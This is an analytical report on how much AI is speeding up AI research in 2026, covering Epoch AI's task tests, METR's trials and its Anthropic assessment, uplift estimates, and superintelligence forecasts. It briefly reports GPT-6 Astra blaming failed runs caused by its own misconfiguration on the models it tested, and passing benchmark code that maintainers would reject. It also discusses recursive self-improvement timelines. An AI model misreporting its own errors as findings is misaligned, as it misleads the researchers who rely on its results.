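In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if a person had submitted it.

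In one failure that bears directly on AI research, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then reported the failed runs as a key finding about what the models could do, without noticing that its own mistake had caused them. In general, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

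The result was the same with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard in November. The six included the two models in the title, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Epoch AI doesn't build leading models, so these tasks are only a rough guide to work inside an AI company. AI work that meets only some of a task's requirements can still help a person who checks and corrects it. Tadepalli's model leaves out this partial help because it assumes AI either can do a task or can't. The list of failures is also getting shorter. Epoch AI dropped one chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step.

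Automatic tests can miss this kind of weakness. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

Some evidence from inside AI companies is more favourable to the models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than the human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. They also report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but seldom solve complex debugging problems. Research judgement may include several skills, and AI could be better than people at choosing the next step in a project but still worse at deciding which projects are worth doing.

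### Whether the jump in mathematics will reach AI research

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that AI research needs less of this judgement than people think. He points to mathematics, where models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026, OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel expects similarly fast progress in AI research, which is a large part of why he now forecasts superintelligence by 2030.

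Patel quotes Toby Ord's objection that AI can automate proofs but has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that the ability matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so they may value a new concept more than a long list of proofs. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or the model more capable, and they can use one that works even if nobody knows why.

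His example is the transformer. Researchers had already identified one of its main ingredients, a method called attention, before the design appeared in 2017. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier. If so, a tireless system that knew the whole literature might find similar combinations that people have missed.

However, it is much easier to see in hindsight which ingredients belonged together. In 2015, an AI would have had to pick that combination out of a great many others, most of them useless. Testing is also harder than in mathematics, where a computer can check a finished formal proof with certainty and little computation. A new training method needs a training run, and a small run would have understated how much the transformer helped. Patel's route replaces judgement with a large search, so the supply of chips for experiments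 matters more.

Another objection is that AI research has fewer clear answers than Patel assumes. Cindy Wu, whose post Patel discusses, writes that somebody has to define a score that AI can't cheat before anyone can improve it. Wu thinks turning vague goals into such scores is most of the work of building AGI. Liu and colleagues likewise warn that if the score differs from the real goal, self-improvement can go in the wrong direction, and errors can build up from one round to the next.

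In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good scores already exist. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and developers can measure exactly how well it predicts text it has never seen. For more general ability, he suggests measuring how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open problems in mathematics it solves, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

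His answer is convincing for the first stage of training but less so for the rest, as games show. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. That is rapid progress on a long task, but the game has a clear measure of success. The pilot experiment at Epoch AI also produced numbers, but GPT-6 Astra drew the wrong conclusion from them.

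Patel also argues that better learning methods are useful far beyond the problems researchers first test them on. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also worked for general text and images. Developers first built reasoning models around school mathematics and simple coding problems, and those methods now help in many other areas. These are strong examples, but the benefit has been uneven. Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't replace his video editor. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

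Patel grants that today's models are worse than people at almost all work. But he claims that AI good enough at AI research could fit as much progress into one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that the resulting models would have the general abilities that today's models lack.

Wu's remaining doubt is about training data, which somebody has to produce for each new ability. Patel and the Princeton student Jerry Han compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in other fields, so Patel expects AI to be able to do so too.

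This helps his case for the first stage of training. Open-ended work may need different data, such as examples of good judgement, and filtering public text won't produce those if few people ever wrote them down. The early evidence on large-scale search is also discouraging. In the experiment described earlier, agents soon almost stopped finding ways to speed up a small model's training. Repeating that experiment with each new generation of models, at much larger budgets, would directly test whether search can substitute for judgement.

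## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

Estimates of how much AI speeds up technical work range from a slight slowdown to a twelvefold gain. AI tools have improved quickly, which explains part of the spread, but the estimates also measure different things.

Suppose a researcher called Amara spends half her time writing code and half choosing experiments and interpreting results. AI lets her write code ten times as fast but doesn't help with the rest. A project that used to take her 100 hours now takes 55, so she gets about 1.8 times as much done. Software progress also needs chips for experiments. If labour and chips matter equally and every researcher gets the same boost as Amara, software improves about 1.35 times as fast. If half of all AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster coding doesn't affect, the overall pace of progress rises by only 17%. Amara could therefore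 truthfully say in a survey that AI makes her ten times as fast at coding, even though her company's models improve only slightly faster than before.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains labour uplift with a thought experiment. A company has a fourfold uplift if it would be just as happy to give up its AI in exchange for staff who did four hours' work in every hour, in meetings as well as at the keyboard.

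### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers picked tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Afterwards they thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The slowdown is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. The misjudgement may still matter, because it is hard to guess how long a task would have taken without AI.

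METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the original developers and 4% less for the new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. METR concludes that AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026, but its data are very weak evidence of how much.

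METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. People often use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an interactive dashboard for their data, and doing these tasks much faster adds little value. Labour uplift is closer to the gain in value, so surveys that ask only about speed tend to overstate it.

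Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's records of its own code avoid some of these problems. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The company acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

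METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that if the new code were as good as the old, and researchers used to spend half their time coding, the increase would imply a labour uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.8, under the simplest economic model.

The uplift hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other research work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers would have moved most of their time to other work. To produce eight times as much code, they would have had to write it about 23 times as fast, and the time saved would have given an uplift of 2.75. If code is a very good replacement, they would now spend nearly all their time on it, so they would need to write it only about four times as fast, and the uplift would be 3.1.

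The quality of the code matters more. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. After adjusting for this, and for AI helping less with the most important code, Kwa gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. His central estimate is higher, at about 2.5, and excludes any help with work other than coding. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

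In March 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at 4, which Redwood Research thought very unlikely to be right. In April, Anthropic described the effect on its overall pace of progress as "well short" of a doubling. That is compatible with Kwa's estimate, because research needs compute as well as labour. Using weights suggested by Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa calculates that an uplift of 2.8 makes research 1.8 times as fast, and that an uplift of about 3.5 would double its speed.

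### How fast time horizons are growing

METR's time horizon measures the abilities of the models themselves, mostly on tasks that a computer can mark. METR (2026) found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold if it doubled every seven months.

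Most of that change happened before the past year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier version of the chart. Epoch AI also found that three of the four capability measures it examined, including the time horizon, had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. People invented those models, so a faster trend doesn't show that AI is doing the research. The update covers only public models, so it would miss faster progress in unreleased ones.

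The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the time horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. A time horizon estimated at 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the others.

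Equal steps on the scale also don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR's update also includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

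### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the overall pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't try those models. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

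Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

Some of the evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main results.

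| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the 1.9 estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed gives a wider range, which extends down to almost no acceleration. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

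METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's record the better guide.

Unreleased models strengthen the case that the trend has changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), points out that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. The newer unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, and they raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

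METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thinks factors besides AI played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that progress is about 1.7 times as fast because of AI alone, and they have since moved their forecasts earlier.

The 80% is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. So far, AI is mostly helping people do research. According to METR, it can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers described "signs of life".

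*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, holding back further acceleration. This finding matters a great deal for the compute objection, but outsiders can't examine it because Anthropic redacted the details.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, saying that the information could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also discloses that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

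METR's record and prior expectations make its judgement easier to trust. It published the trial in which AI slowed developers down, and it has criticised Anthropic's earlier claims about risk. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### How much faster researchers must be working

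If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have helped researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates a labour uplift of about 10. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Her calculation runs as follows:

1. **From overall progress to software.** Effective compute grows through larger training runs and better software. Training compute isn't growing any faster than before, so software has to provide all the acceleration. If software used to account for half of the growth, it must now improve three times as fast to double the total. If it used to account for two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses 2 to 3, because both METR's estimate and AI's share of the acceleration are uncertain.
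2. **From software to labour.** Better software takes experiments as well as researchers, and the supply of chips for experiments isn't growing faster either. If labour and experiments matter equally, in the Cobb-Douglas sense, the labour uplift must be the square of the software speed-up, which gives 4 to 9.
3. **From the start of the acceleration to today.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while hiring continues at about its old rate. The uplift has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace, so Cotra settles on about 10.

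The second step depends heavily on how much labour matters and how easily it can replace experiments. The table shows the labour uplift needed under different assumptions. In the first three rows, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1.

| Assumption | Software 2 times as fast | Software 2.5 times as fast | Software 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour has 55% of the weight, as Greenblatt suggests | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
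| Labour has half the weight, as Cotra assumes | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| Labour has a third of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill assume | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| Equal weights, σ of 0.71 | 5.2 | 11 | 22 |
| Equal weights, σ of 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

In the last row, even unlimited labour could not quite double the speed of software progress. If METR is right about the pace and its cause, a bottleneck that tight is unlikely. This evidence is indirect because AI may also have found ways to run the same experiments with less compute.

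The third step could be much larger than Cotra allows. Suppose software would normally have tripled in a year, the return on research, *r*, is 1, and doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress. If progress runs at two and a half times the old speed, the required uplift starts at about 6 and rises to 14 after three months and 32 after six. Hardly anyone believes that Anthropic's researchers have an uplift of 32. So either the AI-driven part of the acceleration is very recent or smaller than METR thinks, or returns to research are higher than 1, or AI is helping in some way besides adding labour.

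Kwa estimated that an uplift of only 3.5 was needed for a doubling because he meant a doubling of research speed, not overall progress, and didn't include the third step. The two estimates are also closer if METR's central figure is too high. If the overall pace is only 1.3 times the old one, the first two steps give an uplift between 2.1 and 2.6, about the same as Kwa's estimate for mid-2026.

Cotra notes that her figure is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October, on average. METR treats this as very loose evidence. In METR's own survey, the median gain in value was about half to two-thirds of the median gain in speed. At the same ratio, Anthropic's 12 times the speed would mean an uplift of 6 to 8, which is still within the range from Cotra's second step. But developers have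 previously been wrong even about whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down, so the polls add little support for Cotra's figure.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the threshold is met only if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

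Anthropic's public position has moved towards that threshold over the year. In February 2026 it argued that the risk from automated research was low, but METR (2026) judged that the argument didn't adequately support this conclusion and that the staff survey behind it provided little evidence. In August the company reported that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

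The private version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was less reassuring than the public one. According to Brinsa, its central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and concludes that the public report understated how much AI was speeding up AI research. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thinks it already has.

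Whether a company has reached the policy's threshold may depend on the baseline. METR compared the past year with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and it warns that Anthropic may have been unusually slow for part of that time. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher than that average, so a company could move at twice its average pace without reaching the threshold. The policy also requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the speedup, so nobody has to determine whether AI accounts for 80% or 50% of it.

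### Whether the acceleration is visible from outside

If AI is making research much faster, there should be more discoveries. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) searched public records up to August 2026 for such an increase.

The clearest change is in computer security. Developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 in roughly the first seven months of 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. Microsoft was disclosing vulnerabilities at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate, though it credited AI in only 1.3% of the disclosures. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited grew much more slowly, so many of the new ones may be less serious, or attackers may not have used them yet.

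Mathematics had probably accelerated too, but METR found this hard to measure. New papers in combinatorics nearly doubled from 377 in January to 743 in July, but this shows only that people were writing more. By August, AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists. The evidence became much stronger in September, when OpenAI's models solved a Millennium Prize problem.

METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the area closest to AI research. It tracked seven long-running efforts to make software more efficient, including the Stockfish chess program, which kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. In the most relevant effort, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. They have cut the training time about 700-fold since 2019, but METR counted only five contributions credited to AI, which made up a fairly small share of the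 progress. Gains had been steady since September 2025 after several quiet months, and some may have come from people who used AI without mentioning it.

This is a reasonable objection to claims that research in general has accelerated. It is weaker against claims about Anthropic, because AI companies have good reason to keep better training methods secret and may have better tools than outsiders do. Anthropic, for instance, limits how much the public version of its Claude Fable 5 model will help develop leading language models. The November assessment largely answers the objection about secrecy, because METR saw internal data and still found an acceleration. It doesn't explain why outsiders' algorithms had not improved faster, and the most helpful comparison, with Anthropic's own algorithmic progress, is redacted.

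Revenue is another public sign, but a misleading one. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, combined growth would have sped up even if neither company's growth had.

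### What the scores leave out

Benchmark scores can rise for reasons unrelated to better research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in scores with Mythos Preview, suggests two possible reasons. Anthropic may optimise more heavily for the benchmarks it uses internally, so its index may be higher than Epoch AI's independent one. Mythos Preview may also have used an unusually large amount of compute, in which case progress would slow again once compute returned to its trend.

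METR's data are strong evidence against the second possibility, since later internal models continued the faster trend and training compute wasn't growing faster. The first is harder to dismiss because most of METR's evidence besides benchmarks is secret, and the benchmarks are running out of tasks hard enough to separate the best models.

METR's estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. METR lists this among the reasons it may have overstated the acceleration. The models that failed to design a single useful test for METR's staff come from the same period of rapid progress. Faisal reports that in OpenAI's own data, models also fall short of people on open-ended work that needs judgement. Anthropic may be improving its models twice as fast as before at coding and mathematics, while their research judgement improves at the old rate or more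 slowly. If so, this could be a growth spurt of the kind described in the previous section.

All of the internal evidence comes from Anthropic, which may not be typical. If Anthropic was slow before October 2025 and then caught up with its rivals, its pace could double without the world's best models improving twice as fast. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers fits that explanation, but it also fits METR's suggestion that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Equally detailed evidence from OpenAI or Google would help distinguish the two explanations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that he supported giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.

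## Forecast models for the arrival of superintelligence

A forecaster who wants to turn today's pace of research into an arrival date also has to judge how far AI still has to go and how much the pace will change. The most detailed public attempt is the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025. The team has revised its forecasts three times since then, and the revisions show which assumptions move the date and by how much.

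### How the model produces a date

The model simulates a leading AI company many times, drawing inputs at random from ranges that the forecasters choose. In each simulation, AI takes over coding and then research taste, and then it improves itself without people.

In the original version, the AI Futures Project bases its coding forecast on METR's time horizon, extending the trend until AI can handle tasks long enough to replace a company's programmers. It then allows for slower growth in chips and staff, which delays the date, and for AI's own help with research, which brings it forward. It also favours faster-than-exponential growth in the time horizon, because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon.

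Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the forecasters, asked whether a time horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. If the time horizon doubles every four months, growing from one month to 100 years takes 3.4 years. The shape of the curve matters even more. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, assuming exponential rather than faster-than-exponential growth delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

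Once AI does all the coding, the company can set up experiments much faster, but it still has to choose good ones. The forecasters therefore estimate how much more a top researcher learns from each experiment than a median researcher, and how quickly AI will improve from the median level to the top level. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported that Eli Lifland had raised his estimate of the top researcher's advantage from 3.7 to 4 after seeing early results from a test of AI's research taste. To estimate how quickly AI will improve, the team looked at how quickly it had passed through the human range on other skills. Kokotajlo's estimate of that speed is still 30% higher than Lifland's.

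The explosion depends on a condition much like *r* > 1, except that the AI researchers improve in taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments, rather than growing in number. With Lifland's median inputs in December 2025, taste alone was not enough, because each doubling of AI's effect on research would have taken 20% longer than the last. The doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations. Compute keeps growing in the model, so superintelligence can arrive even if the feedback loop slows down, but progress then depends on adding more chips. The simulated takeoffs range from a few months to many years.

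The forecasters then adjust the results by hand. Lifland set his median about a year and a half later than the model's, to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. He also raised the chance of superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. In August, Brendan Halstead capped takeoff at two, five or ten years in some simulations and set a minimum of six months in a quarter of them. These corrections are reasonable, but they are guesses about what the model lacks, and the team says many of the model's inputs are intuitive guesses too.

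### Why the dates moved later in 2025

The project became well known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which a company automates coding and then reaches superintelligence, both during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later because they also gave weight to a long tail of later dates. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030.

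In June 2025, a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model behind the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepted a few mistakes but rejected most of the criticisms. When the team built a new model soon afterwards, however, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031 with Lifland's median inputs. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five years as follows:

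| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mainly for time horizons | About 1 year later |
| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | About 2 years later |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | About 1 year later |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | About 1 year later |

Most of the delay came from correcting the model, and much less from new evidence about AI. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled research effort, software progress would stay twice as fast forever, which ignores that ideas get harder to find. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before coding was fully automated.

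### How the scenario compares with events

A detailed scenario can be checked against events as they happen. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August the team gave a range of 70–90%.

The predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons were growing at 104% of the predicted pace when compared with a corrected curve, but at 66% when compared with the curve on the team's original graph, which contained an error. The overall grade of 65% came from averaging within categories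 first, and giving every prediction equal weight would have raised it to 75%.

A critic at Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's boost to research was only 17% of what the team had predicted, and that the 65% figure mainly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. A member of the team replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's forecast. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but the boost to research drives the self-improvement loop, so the critic's point is stronger. However, part of the shortfall arose because the team lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping research when the scenario began.

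At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Earlier dates in 2026

The forecasts then moved earlier again. The table shows each forecaster's median date for the Automated Coder.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
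|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave several reasons for the April change. New models had kept up the fast growth in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a revised judgment about the requirement, independent of the trend, and at a four-month doubling time it alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

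By August, Lifland and colleagues preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Their simplest version assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2 in August, that this quantity doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving May 2028. With an August uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible value, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

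The full model gave an earlier date than this simple version because it assumes that progress speeds up as AI automates more research. The team also ran it with two other starting points, time horizons and revenue, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three led to almost the same date. Their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent measurements would be, because he chose the inputs for all three. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have subconsciously favoured their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs.

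These dates are for automated coding, and superintelligence comes later. In February, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the gap was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. The August model has a somewhat slower takeoff because it includes the time needed to train each new system. Kokotajlo then gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which would precede superintelligence, would arrive before 2029. That is about a year after his median date for the Automated Coder.

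### The November forecasts

Three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecasts much more. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave median dates for a SAR between May and November 2027, and a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Lifland now expected a SAR at least two years before the date he had given in August for an Automated Coder, which is easier to build.

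The team used several methods, and their results differ by more than a year.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much uplift each capability point adds | July or December 2027 |
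| Tom Davidson's toy model of an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

The straight-line method assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, so it forecasts a SAR in 2027 without relying on an intelligence explosion. Its weak point is the starting level, because nobody has a good measure of research taste. The method based on staff reports also leaves out further acceleration, but the reported figures may be too high.

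The fourth method accounts for the way each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index now seems to raise research speed by a larger percentage than earlier points did. It gives a date of December if staff are accurately reporting how much AI speeds up their work, and July if AI was making no meaningful difference a year ago. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence within about a year, but only if software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. A SAR would have to come before that.

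For the last method, the team kept only those of its existing simulations in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold by November 2026. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September. The evidence for that is mixed. In a preliminary test by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on tasks with checkable answers, and the models that Epoch AI tested in October still misread their own experiments. When the team also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months was slower than in most of the simulations that matched the November figure alone.

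### Why the model missed the speed-up

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The team looked at changes to the model's inputs and structure but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

Kokotajlo's August input for coding uplift was 2, which at his growth rate would have reached about 2.5 by November. But on Cotra's assumptions in the previous section, progress that is 1.7 times as fast requires software to improve 2.4 times as fast, which takes a labour uplift of nearly 6 across all research work. So either AI was helping researchers far more than the team thought, or METR's estimate is too high. If METR is right, the team probably overcorrected in December 2025, when it added two years to the forecast by lowering its estimate of how much AI helps before full coding automation.

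Discarding every simulation that disagrees with METR also ignores the chance that METR is wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance that the speed-up is real, and thinks METR would report one 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After reading the report, the forecaster should put the probability of a real speed-up at 25%. Starting from 30%, the same report would raise it to 77%. Both results are well below the 100% that filtering assumes. How far to move depends on how much the August model deserved to be trusted, and given its history, a starting figure well above 4% seems reasonable.

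### What the revisions say about reliability

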